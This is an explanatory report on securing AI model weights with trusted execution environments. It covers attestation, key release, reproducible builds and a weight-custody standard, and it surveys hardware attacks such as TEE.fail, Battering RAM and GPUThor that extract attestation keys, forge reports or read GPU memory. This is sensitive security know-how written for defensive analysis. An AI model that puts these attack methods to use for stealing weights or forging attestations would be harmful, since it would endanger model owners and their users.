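A virtual machine cannot decrypt the weight file until it gets the key from a key service, which is usually on another computer. The key service cannot tell from the request alone whether it came from a confidential virtual machine or from an ordinary one running the same software, whose memory the host can read. Attestation lets the key service distinguish them by having the processor sign a statement of what it has loaded, using a signing key that the host's software should never be able to reach.

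### Measuring what the machine loads

A measurement is a hash, a short value computed from data. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash. In measured boot, a machine hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the result with the earlier hashes, so the final value depends on what software the machine loaded and in what order.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain AMD's version, which is a good example because it is simple. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, assembles the virtual machine's initial memory one page at a time. For page k it computes

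mₖ = SHA-384(mₖ₋₁, SHA-384(contents of page k), address, type, permissions)

where m is the measurement so far and SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Loading the same page at another address gives a different result, and so does swapping two pages. An attacker who adds a malicious page cannot cancel its effect with a cleverly chosen later page, since that would mean breaking SHA-384.

The launch measurement typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel and its command line, a small initial file system and the starting state of the processor. It leaves out anything the machine loads later, such as programs on a disk or code from the network. On a model server, that could easily be most of the software, including the serving program and Nvidia's drivers.

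The usual remedy is to extend the chain. The owner can put a hash of the whole disk on the measured command line, and Linux's dm-verity feature then rejects any disk block that does not match. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) explain in *They don't care about this* that software can update four of Intel TDX's five measurement registers while the machine runs. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) points to virtual TPMs, software versions of the security chip in most PCs, as another way to keep recording evidence after startup.

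The measurement covers the code that loads the weights, but not the weights themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that contains no secrets, because anyone with the image can reverse-engineer it. The loader fetches the encrypted weights after it starts, so one approved measurement can serve many models and changes only when the code does.

### The signed report and its certificates

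Once it is running, the virtual machine can ask the Secure Processor for an attestation report of about one kilobyte. The fields that matter most to a model owner are:

- the measurement;
- the launch policy, including whether debugging is on, which would defeat the protection;
- the versions of the processor's firmware and microcode, and which security fixes are active;
- 64 bytes that the virtual machine fills in itself.

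The Secure Processor signs the report with a key that it derives from secrets fused into the chip at the factory and from the firmware version. Each chip has a different key, and a firmware update changes it. Someone who learns the key for an old, flawed firmware version should not be able to compute the key for the new one.

The key service still has to check that the signature came from an AMD chip, which it does using certificates, signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular holder. AMD's root key signs a certificate for each processor family's key, the family key signs a certificate for each chip's key, and the chip's key signs the report. The factory secrets are the hardware root of trust because no lower layer can verify them.

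To check a report, the key service fetches the certificates, verifies each signature up to the root and checks that AMD has not revoked any of them. It needs its own copy of the root certificate, because if it downloaded the root each time, someone on the network could substitute a fake root and sign anything. Asad and colleagues also recommend rejecting firmware below a minimum version. These checks establish only that the report is genuine, so the key service still has to compare the contents with the expected values.

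Intel's chain is longer. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), one Intel-signed SGX enclave signs the report about the virtual machine, a second enclave certifies the first one's key, and Intel's certificates authenticate the platform. The GPU has its own attestation, with Nvidia as the root of trust. A key service can check the GPU's attestation itself or leave that to the software in the virtual machine, whose code the service has already checked.

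Attestation depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a report for software that never ran, and researchers have done this on one generation of AMD processors.

### How the key reaches the machine

Developers normally protect weights with envelope encryption, which uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a key encryption key encrypts ("wraps") the data key. The wrapped data key can be kept in ordinary storage next to the weights. The key encryption key stays in the KMS, which unwraps data keys on request but never releases its own key. The KMS therefore only has to decrypt a few dozen bytes instead of terabytes of weights. Replacing the key encryption key requires wrapping the data key again, but not re-encrypting the weights.

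Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline how a TEE gets the data key. With a freshness check that Asad and colleagues describe, the exchange goes like this:

1. The virtual machine starts, and the processor measures it.
2. The virtual machine generates a temporary key pair. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt, and the private key stays in protected memory.
3. The KMS sends a random number that it has never used before.
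4. The virtual machine hashes the public key together with the random number, puts the result in the 64 free bytes and asks the processor for a signed report.
5. It sends the KMS the report, the public key and the wrapped data key. The host carries these messages but cannot usefully change them.
6. The KMS verifies the certificates and the signature. It compares the measurement, debug setting and firmware version with its policy, then recomputes the hash to confirm that the public key and the random number are the ones in the report.
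7. If everything matches, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the data key with its private key, and the weights with the data key.

People are most likely to leave out the binding of the public key in steps 4 and 6. Without it, a malicious host could start a genuine TEE, collect a genuine report and forward it to the KMS with the host's own public key. The KMS would accept the report and send the data key to the host. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the general point that evidence about an environment has to be tied separately to whoever is at the other end of the connection.

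The random number matters less here. An attacker who resends an old report gets back a data key encrypted for the old temporary key, and can't decrypt it unless they have since obtained the matching private key. Checking the number is still useful because it takes almost no computation and prevents old reports from being accepted.

Large services often run many programs in containers (isolated software packages) on one confidential virtual machine. The launch measurement covers the machine but not the containers that start later. In *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, the company Confidential AI explains that two different containers on the same machine therefore present the same attestation, so a KMS that checked only launch measurements would let any container fetch any other's secrets. If an owner rented out a model this way, the customer's own container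 might be able to request the key to the weights. Confidential AI had to create a separate identity for each workload, and its policy now covers the exact container image and the arguments that start it.

### Where the key service sits

Even a perfect attestation exchange protects the weights only as well as the KMS protects its own key and policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the KMS.

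| Location of the KMS | What it adds to the TCB for the weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | The provider, plus every account that can edit the key's policy | Few technical ones; some services can already check attestations |
| The model owner's own machine | That machine, its administrators and the owner's code for checking attestations | Building a secure KMS and connecting to it over an outside network |
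| Inside the TEE | The KMS code, on hardware the owner already trusts | Keeping the key across restarts |

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from editing the key's policy, as described in the first section. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example using Amazon's key service. Even if the policy allows decryption only for a TEE with the approved measurement, an attacker who takes over one of the developer's Amazon administrator accounts can add themselves to the list of those allowed to decrypt.

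An attacker who can edit the key-release policy can get the key without forging a report or running code in the TEE. The attestation checks still work, but the edited policy doesn't require attestation from the attacker. Permission to edit the policy therefore amounts to permission to read the weights, so the TCB includes everyone who has that permission or can grant it. The TCB also includes the provider, which runs the key service and could bypass the policy.

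Logging every decryption would help the developer notice such a theft, though probably only after it had happened. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights. That gives an attacker much less time to use a stolen account.

If the KMS runs on the model owner's own machine, someone who has taken over the cloud account can't change the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this "eliminates the risk of policy edits", which seems too strong, because the owner's administrators, or an attacker who breaks into the machine, can still edit the policy there. The arrangement suits a developer that distrusts its cloud company more than its own staff, since it does little to shut the staff out. The owner also has to write the code that checks attestations. If that code validates signatures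 incorrectly, an attacker can replace the approved image with a malicious one and still get the key.

A KMS inside the TEE satisfies RAND's rule on keys, and no administrator ever has a copy of the key. But a TEE without permanent storage loses the key when it shuts down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping one TEE running all the time with the key in its encrypted memory, which they admit complicates the engineering. With this design, a power cut could destroy the only key to the encrypted weights. The owner can guard against that by running several such TEEs in different places, or by keeping a backup of the key, though an attacker could steal the backup.

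Some designs protect the key from the host but don't meet RAND's condition. Confidential AI, for example, runs its key service in a confidential virtual machine, separate from the one that serves the model. The host cannot read the key or change the policy in memory. But the model provider creates the key and uploads it, so a copy has existed outside the TEE.

Somebody has to maintain the KMS's policy, wherever the KMS is. If an owner retires a serving image because of a security flaw but forgets to remove its measurement from the policy, an attacker can start the old image and exploit the flaw to get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The attacker needs only a copy of the old image and a suitable machine, and the attestation report would be genuine.

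Every cipher has a limit on how much data one key can safely encrypt, and model weights are so large that they reach such limits sooner than most data. AES-GCM, for example, can encrypt at most about 64 GiB in one message, so the 4-terabyte model from the first section would need at least 59 separately encrypted pieces.

### What a valid report proves

If the hardware is sound, a valid AMD attestation report shows that a genuine AMD processor, with particular firmware, started a protected virtual machine from a particular set of bytes. It also shows that software in that virtual machine chose the report's 64 free bytes. This is narrower than proof that the machine is running trustworthy software, which is how people often sum up attestation.

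Attestation does not show that the code is free of flaws or will keep a secret. Asad and colleagues note that the processor will correctly measure and sign an image that contains a back door. A serving program with a debugging command that writes the weights to disk has a stable measurement, and if the owner approves that measurement, the KMS will release the key to the program every time.

An attestation report also doesn't show whether the machine has been compromised since launch. If an attacker breaks into the serving program an hour after launch, the launch measurement stays the same. An attacker who gets in before the virtual machine requests its report can have the processor sign a public key the attacker chose, and the KMS would then send the data key to the attacker.

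The attestation report also does not identify the building where the chip is located. This matters because vendors exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, and someone who keeps the machine in a private laboratory can take as long as they like to carry one out. *Proof of Cloud* proposes to supplement Intel's checks with evidence about the environment around the processor.

### From audited source code to the running program

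The owner can partly close this gap by reading the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party with something at stake be able to audit the source of the program in the TEE, either as joint owners or because it is open source. The model owner checks for ways the program could reveal weights, and the other parties check for ways it could reveal users' data. A small program is much easier to audit, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

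The processor measures the compiled program, though, and nobody can tell from the hash alone which source code the program was built from. The builder, or an intruder in the build system, can still add code that is not in the audited source. Trusted execution makes the build system a more attractive target because an attacker can no longer read the weights from the host, while code added during the build runs inside the TEE with an approved measurement and receives the decryption key.

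If a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code, compiler and settings always produce exactly the same bytes, a second party can compile the audited source, compute the measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation report. An attacker would then have to compromise both parties' build systems in the same way. This can still happen if both parties download the same malicious compiler, because their results will match.

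Few applications that use TEEs have reproducible measurements. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 such applications from a public list of SGX software and from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces. Only 27 had published both source code and a reference to compare it with. The team reproduced the measurements for seven of these from public documentation alone, and for three more with help from the developers. They could not reproduce the measurements for the other 105, or 91 percent.

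Most of the builds failed to match for trivial reasons. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, a toolkit for decentralized applications, produced a different binary because the compiler recorded the name of its working folder. The team could reproduce Gramine, the library operating system for SGX, only on Debian 11, although the documentation named a version of Ubuntu. Versions of the Nginx web server and the MongoDB database for SGX generate a new certificate during each build, so no two builds match. Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises private contracts, signs its SGX program with an undisclosed key as part of the build, so users can read the source code but cannot confirm that the running program was built from it.

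Tools designed for repeatable builds, such as Nix and Bazel, seem to help. Three of the seven commercial projects that used them were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that named no build system. These numbers are small, and better-organized teams may be more likely to choose such tools. In interviews, ten of twelve SGX developers said they did not prioritize or even consider reproducibility, but five of the twelve considered it essential for security, and one participant called it "an assumption" without which the system breaks.

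The 91 percent figure overstates the problem for a large AI developer. About a quarter of the projects were academic prototypes, more than four-fifths used SGX, and only three used TDX. A developer that writes its own serving program also doesn't need outsiders to be able to reproduce it. It can build the program on two separate systems under different administrators and compare the results itself. The amount of software is more likely to cause difficulty, since the measured software in a confidential virtual machine includes an operating system, and a single component that compiles differently each time changes the measurement.

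If a build isn't reproducible, an analyst can compile the audited source, use a tool such as BinDiff to match its functions to those in the released binary, and examine the differences. This takes skill and time for every release. It is also weaker evidence than a reproducible build, because the analyst has to judge which differences are harmless and could miss a back door designed to look harmless.

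A newer approach is to run the build itself in a TEE. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system that builds software in a confidential virtual machine with a published measurement. The machine records the source version, dependencies, compiler and output in a document, then puts the document's hash in the 64 free bytes of its attestation report. Anyone can check the signature and compare a few hashes without compiling anything, and the build does not have to be repeatable. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses an attested build when the source code is secret. The public report contains only a hash of the source, a hash of the build settings and the resulting measurement. An auditor who has read the source under a confidentiality agreement could confirm that its hash matches the one in the report.

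An owner who relies on an attested build also needs a reason to trust the system that produced it. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) treats the build system as another machine whose evidence the owner must check, and continues back until the chain reaches hardware that the owner accepts. Arko and Asad sensibly end the chain by making their build machine's image reproducible, so that only this image has to meet that strict standard. But attested builds rely on the same processor makers as the server that runs the model. Someone who learns to forge one vendor's attestations may be able to forge the evidence for both the build and the server. Comparing two independent builds doesn't depend on the vendor's signatures.

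### The Weight Custody Manifest

Every owner who releases keys this way has had to write their own policies and checks. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published a proposed common format called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for developers whose customers want to run a closed model on their own machines, where the main threat to the weights is the customer. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, says it "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products protect the customer from the model.

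The manifest is a document that ties the identity of a set of weights to the measurements of the serving software that may use them and the kinds of hardware evidence a server must present. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. Siddique explains the process in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The key exchange is much like the one above, with a single-use challenge and a temporary public key bound to the attestation. If the manifest requires a GPU, the key service also checks the GPU's attestation.

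Siddique ran the public example to show how the measurement affects key release. The example creates a manifest, signs it with both parties' keys and configures the key service to accept only that manifest. It then requests the key twice, with different measurements of the serving software. The service released the key for the approved measurement and refused the changed one with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". The service cannot distinguish malicious changes from harmless ones, so a routine update to the serving software would also lose access until the parties approve its measurement.

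Signing the policy makes the attack on the Amazon account harder. An intruder who adds a measurement to the manifest invalidates both signatures, and the KMS rejects a new manifest that the intruder writes and signs. However, an intruder with full control of the custodian's machine could change the settings that determine which manifest the KMS accepts or, if the machine isn't itself a TEE, read the key from memory. Where the KMS runs therefore matters as much as it does with an unsigned policy.

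The demonstration used no real chips. Pogorelec reports that the key service and the "protected" server run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. The example doesn't load any weights. All 91 cases in the accompanying test suite pass, but the suite checks signatures against made-up root certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on GPUs. The tests show that the software's logic follows the specification, but they don't show whether a real server keeps the key secret.

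OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those runs would be much better evidence, but OPAQUE wrote the format itself, and outsiders who try the public version would have to set up their own hardware to repeat them.

The manifest also puts a time limit on the key. A server must renew its authorization at set intervals or stop serving and erase its copy of the key. Microsoft recommends the same arrangement, which it calls a renewable lease, because a machine's state can change after the first check. Renewal lets the owner cut off a server after discovering a flaw in its software. It requires a clock that the customer cannot turn back, and Siddique acknowledges in an article for the Agentic AI Foundation that a state change in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. A lapsed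 lease also doesn't protect weights that have already left the server, and Siddique warns that an approved program with an export function can still export them.

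## Attacks that have broken trusted hardware

A key service releases a model's key to whoever presents the right signed report, so the weights are safe only if only a genuine processor can sign one. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that Intel's servers no longer meet this condition. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team extracted the signing key from a fully updated machine using equipment that cost less than $1,000, which let them sign reports for software that had never run in a TEE.

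The TEE.fail attack broke the assumption that an observer can learn nothing from encrypted memory. Other attacks have broken the assumptions that memory returns what the processor stored there, that a chip's root secret stays hidden, and that one program on a GPU cannot alter another's memory. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine, while others need only software.

### Encryption that repeats itself

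Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the result depends only on the data, its address and a key that stays the same while the virtual machine runs. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, write the method used by AMD and others as

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a)

Here v is the value, a is its address, T turns the address into a mask m, P is the cipher and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. Nothing in the formula changes between one write and the next. With invented numbers, an onlooker might see this:

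| Write | Address | Value (hidden) | Encrypted value (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 8F2C |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 41D9 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 8F2C |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | B730 |

The onlooker cannot decrypt 8F2C but can tell that address 100 holds the same value after the third write as after the first. Anyone who knows the first value therefore also knows the third. The onlooker learns nothing from the fourth write, because it goes to a different address, which has a different mask.

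This does little direct harm to weights. The cipher works on 16-byte blocks, each holding eight 16-bit weights, and nobody can build a lookup table of all 2¹²⁸ possible blocks. Data that takes only a few possible values is much more vulnerable. Cryptographic programs produce such data when they process a secret key a few bits at a time, so attackers go after the keys.

Intel's older SGX for personal computers did not have this problem, because it changed the encryption on every write. That requires a counter for each block of memory. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes, a terabyte of memory would need another 125 gigabytes for counters. The counters would not fit on the chip, so they would have to be stored in the same memory that the attacker can reach, with further checks to stop anyone from restoring old ones. Each memory access could then take several extra reads.

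Intel dropped the changing encryption, and with it the integrity and replay protection, to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Large models need the extra memory, since even a small language model does not fit in 512 megabytes. The weakness also extends beyond American chips. *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, by Peng, Li and Zhang, studies attacks that swap, replay or compare encrypted blocks, and its analysis includes CSV, the equivalent technology from the Chinese company Hygon.

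### An attestation key from the memory bus

TEE.fail uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets a device record the traffic. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had already monitored a memory bus to see which addresses a protected program used, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. By published estimates, such a setup cost about $170,000, and some companies that relied on TEEs cited the expense as a reason not to worry. Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail setup from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

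The same universities had demonstrated WireTap shortly before. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, that attack extracted an SGX attestation key from a server with DDR4, the older generation of memory, and also cost less than $1,000. TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, which current servers use.

Intel's attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a single enclave that Intel has signed. While that enclave computes a signature, it repeatedly looks up entries in a table of publicly known values, and secret bits determine which entry it reads. Deterministic encryption let the researchers recognize the entries and work out the secret after observing only one signature.

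The researchers also needed control of the host's operating system, because their device could monitor only one memory channel and a TDX server has at least 16. They modified the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through that channel. An attacker therefore needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, both of which the machine's operator always has.

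The team did not obtain AMD's attestation key, which, unlike Intel's, does not pass through main memory. But they did take a signing key from an ordinary cryptographic program running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it did not prevent this attack because an interposer reads the wires directly, without going through the hypervisor.

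The researchers also extracted a key directly from an enclave of the Secret Network, a blockchain platform, and used it to obtain the network's master key. They did this without attacking the attestation system, so better protection for attestation keys would not have stopped them. The temporary private key that protects a model server's data key in transit from the key service is probably a similar weak point. An attacker who recorded that exchange and later extracted the private key could decrypt the weights.

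### A borrowed GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues then used their stolen Intel key against dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running software in TDX virtual machines. They forged Intel's report on the virtual machine and paired it with a genuine Nvidia report from a GPU in a different computer.

Both reports passed. The software inside the virtual machine is supposed to confirm that it is using the GPU it checked, and a verifier trusts that software because of the Intel report. If the Intel report is forged, an attacker can get the GPU report from any genuine GPU, wherever it is. The researchers ran a notebook service and a front end for a language model without TEE protection, and both passed Nvidia's attestation. They did not have to break the GPU or learn any of Nvidia's keys.

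For a model owner, this means that a thief could use an ordinary machine to get the data key from the key service. The thief would also need the encrypted weight file and the wrapped data key, which are usually both kept in ordinary storage. The Intel key can come from any suitable server, including one the thief has bought, so guards around the owner's datacenter would not stop the thief from obtaining it.

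### Memory that returns the wrong data

Battering RAM, which KU Leuven announced the same autumn, exploits the missing replay protection. Its interposer costs less than 50 euros and behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory. It then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, as its designers told The Hacker News (2025), so the processor decrypts old or misplaced data as though it were current. The attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers.

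The same team had presented a simpler version, BadRAM, in 2024, using equipment that SecurityWeek said cost $10. BadRAM makes a memory module report twice its real capacity, so that two addresses lead to the same location and an attacker can use one to bypass protections on the other. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including checks at startup. Battering RAM gets past those checks because it starts interfering with memory only after they finish.

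TDX resisted this attack better. According to a passage from the Battering RAM paper quoted on Hacker News, TDX can store a 28-bit authentication code with each piece of data, in bits that memory normally uses for error correction. The cheap interposer can replay the data but not those bits. A more elaborate device could in theory replay both, so the code makes the attack harder but not impossible.

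### A root secret stolen by software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, needed no physical access to defeat AMD's attestation on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Milan ties its signing keys to the firmware version through a chain of hashes. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret from its fuses as s₂₅₅ and computes

s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), and so on

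Firmware version n receives only the secret sₙ. It can compute the secrets of older versions by hashing sₙ further, but it can't compute those of newer versions because nobody can reverse the hash.

The researchers broke into old firmware through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses but not from writing to them. By observing how writes affected the keys the chip derived, they could infer the root secret and compute the signing key for every firmware version, past or future.

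AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This answer is weak because AMD introduced the chain of hashes so that flaws in old firmware would not endanger new firmware, and an attacker who controls the host can reinstall the old version. The flaw is in startup code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, but a model owner can have the key service reject all Milan processors. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate an attack on later generations.

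Shen and Qin mention several other software attacks from 2025 and 2026, such as RMPocalypse, which let a malicious hypervisor interfere with the table that records who owns each page of memory. AMD fixed such flaws with updates that raise the version number in the attestation report, so a key service can require the fix.

### Side channels that reveal the model

HyperTheft targeted the model directly and involved no key. When Yuan and colleagues developed it, the hypervisor could still read the encrypted memory of an AMD SEV virtual machine. A program that computes a weighted sum may write its running total to the same address many times. If the encrypted total doesn't change between writes, the last product added must have been zero, which reveals something about the weight.

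The team trained a neural network to turn a record of such repeats into weights for a substitute model. The attacker did not need to know the victim model's structure, query the model or have valid inputs for it. More than 8,000 sets of weights generated this way reached 77 to 97 percent accuracy on the victim models' tasks.

These were working substitutes, not copies of the victims' weights. The victim models classified inputs or predicted numbers, and when the number of classes was unknown, the team built a separate substitute for each class. The method would probably not scale to a language model, because it chooses among many thousands of possible tokens. AMD has since hidden the encrypted memory from the hypervisor. An interposer could expose it again, but a server with a confidential GPU computes these sums inside the GPU's package, where neither the hypervisor nor an interposer can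 observe them.

Timing reveals a model's architecture more reliably than its weights. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) interrupted a program in an SGX enclave after each instruction and measured how long each one took. They used these times to recover the architectures of test models with 94 to 97 percent accuracy, depending on the software library. The attacker must control the host and know which library the model uses, but needs no special equipment. The attack doesn't recover weights, but owners also want to hide the architecture.

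Some designs avoid the cost of a confidential GPU by keeping only part of the model in a TEE and sending disguised numbers to an ordinary GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports a flaw in a common version of this design, which saves time by computing a fixed secret in advance and reusing it.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Reading one row of cells over and over can drain charge from neighboring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers had used it against ordinary computers for a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) showed it on a GPU. That attack flipped eight bits in an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card, which was enough to ruin the accuracy of a model in its memory.

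Flipping bits in memory can damage a model's integrity, and later work showed that it can also expose secrets. A GPU's own memory holds its page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in these tables to give an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory, and read a language model's weights from it. They also gained full control of the host computer.

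Nvidia advised switching on error correction, which on these cards repairs one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detects two. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame this defence by flipping far more bits. Tests on four models of workstation card, with error correction off, produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first attack. Some fell close enough together to defeat the correction. Three flips in the same 16 bytes can make the circuit "repair" the wrong bit and report success. Two flips trigger an error alert, but the GPU keeps using the bad data for up to 10 milliseconds, which was long enough for the attack. Finding suitable bits on an A6000 took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

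Nvidia published guidance on August 21, 2026, and the researchers planned to release their code on November 15, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared research computing, summarized the guidance for its members. Nvidia recommends combining error correction with an IOMMU, which restricts which host memory a device can reach, and says this can block or greatly limit the route to the host. But Lin, Qu and colleagues report taking over a host with both protections on, using the one suitable triple flip they had found. Nvidia also recommends datacenter GPUs for customers who need more assurance and acknowledges that a driver update cannot fully solve the problem.

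### Datacenter GPUs with high-bandwidth memory

The vulnerable workstation cards use GDDR6 memory, while the GPUs that run large models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nobody appears to have carried out a Rowhammer attack on a datacenter GPU with HBM. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100, and the stronger GPUThor attack caused none in the gigabyte tested on an A30.

However, HBM is not immune to RowHammer. In *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) flipped bits in a real HBM2 chip in a laboratory and found that it contains defenses its maker had not disclosed. The attacks on the A100 and A30 may therefore have failed only because they did not yet evade those defenses. GDDR6 cards once looked safe in the same way because of error correction.

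There is even less evidence about newer GPUs. In July 2025 The Hacker News reported that the H100 was unaffected because its memory chips correct errors internally. Lin, Qu and colleagues do not consider this conclusive, because multiple bit flips have defeated internal correction in DDR5 memory, but they did not test any GPU with HBM3. An Nvidia notice cited in the GPUBreach paper suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

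All these attacks also require the attacker to run a program on the GPU that holds the weights. If the owner reserves each GPU for one serving program, the attacker must first break into that program. None of the vulnerable cards has Nvidia's confidential mode, so Rowhammer has not yet broken a GPU's TEE.

### The vendors' reply

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Hardware shown vulnerable | What the attacker gets | Vendors' response |
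|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | Intel attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus host software | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel attestation key; keys inside AMD virtual machines | Out of scope |
| BadRAM (2024) | Physical; sometimes software alone | $10 | SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory | Software fixes |
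| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory | Out of scope |
| BadFuse (2026) | Host software and firmware | None | EPYC Milan | AMD's root secret for that chip | No action |
| HyperTheft (2024) | Host software | None | AMD SEV | Substitute weights for small models | Encrypted memory hidden from hypervisor |
| GPUBreach, GPUThor (2026) | A program on the same GPU | None | GDDR6 workstation GPUs | GPU memory and control of the host | Advice on settings |

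In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel accepts that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, for the same reason. Both companies had published this limit beforehand, so the attacks did not break any protection they had promised. But the attacks showed that the limit excludes protection against anyone with $50 and a few minutes alone with a server, though it had sounded as if it concerned only well-funded laboratories.

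The exclusion is reasonable for a developer that runs its model in its own guarded building. An attacker there has to get someone to the server to open it and insert a board in a memory slot, and also has to take over the host's software. Remote attackers, who are far more numerous, cannot do this, and the TEE still protects against them. A determined state might manage it by bribing a technician.

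Even this developer must guard against attestation reports forged elsewhere. Its key service should keep a list of the individual processors in the building and refuse all others. Every Intel and AMD report can be traced to a particular chip, so the service would reject reports signed with a key stolen from a second-hand server. This is one of the easiest defenses to set up because the developer already knows which chips it owns.

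In a rented datacenter, the exclusion means the customer has to trust the cloud company's physical security and staff. Many customers accept that, but confidential computing is often sold as a way to avoid it.

The reply fails when the weights sit on a customer's own servers, as with OPAQUE's manifest, or in a datacenter run by a foreign operator that the owner distrusts. The main adversary then controls the building and the host software, has unlimited time, and needs to succeed only once. An owner should assume that a capable customer who wants the weights can get them from current hardware.

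### Repairs that need new chips

Software cannot fix deterministic encryption. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the encryption circuit in existing processors, and the researchers expect memory-bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A full fix would need encryption that varies with every write, and checks on integrity and freshness. TechRadar notes that these features are hard to extend to large memories. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for them unrealistic, pointing out that Intel discontinued the older SGX partly because of its performance.

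*SecDDR* (2022) proposed a lower-overhead partial repair, in which the processor and the memory module authenticate the traffic between them. This should stop interposer attacks that replay or redirect data, such as Battering RAM. It would not by itself stop TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic. It requires the memory's manufacturer to put a secret key in each module, which adds the manufacturer to the TCB.

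Another option is to keep secrets off the memory bus. The memory in a GPU's package has no slot for an interposer, so an accelerator that decrypts the weights itself, as in Graphcore's experimental design, would protect both the weights and their key from these attacks. RAND's tamper-proof inference device for SL5 takes this approach further.

AMD would have to build write protection for the fuses into future chips. Shen and Qin also suggest turning on error checks that Milan already has but that are off in practice, which would limit how many bits an attacker could change. For Rowhammer, Lin, Qu and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row is used, both of which need new hardware.

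### Guards, seals and proof of location

Until such chips exist, protection has to come from the datacenter's physical security. An interposer is visible in a memory slot, and locked racks, cameras and rules against working alone make it harder to install one unnoticed. Seals that show whether someone has opened a server also help, but only if someone inspects them in time.

A remote model owner also needs evidence that a server is in such a building. Sakurai compares several ways to provide it:

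| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Apparently closed to other organizations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX, TDX | Intel only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance, from *Proof of Cloud* | A cloud provider, through a separate security chip or its virtual version | Confidential virtual machines | Adds that chip's flaws; 300 to 550 milliseconds per check |
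| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organizations jointly | Listed by chip | Costly checks, such as visits by witnesses, and a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Arm's CCA | Depends entirely on that organization's security |

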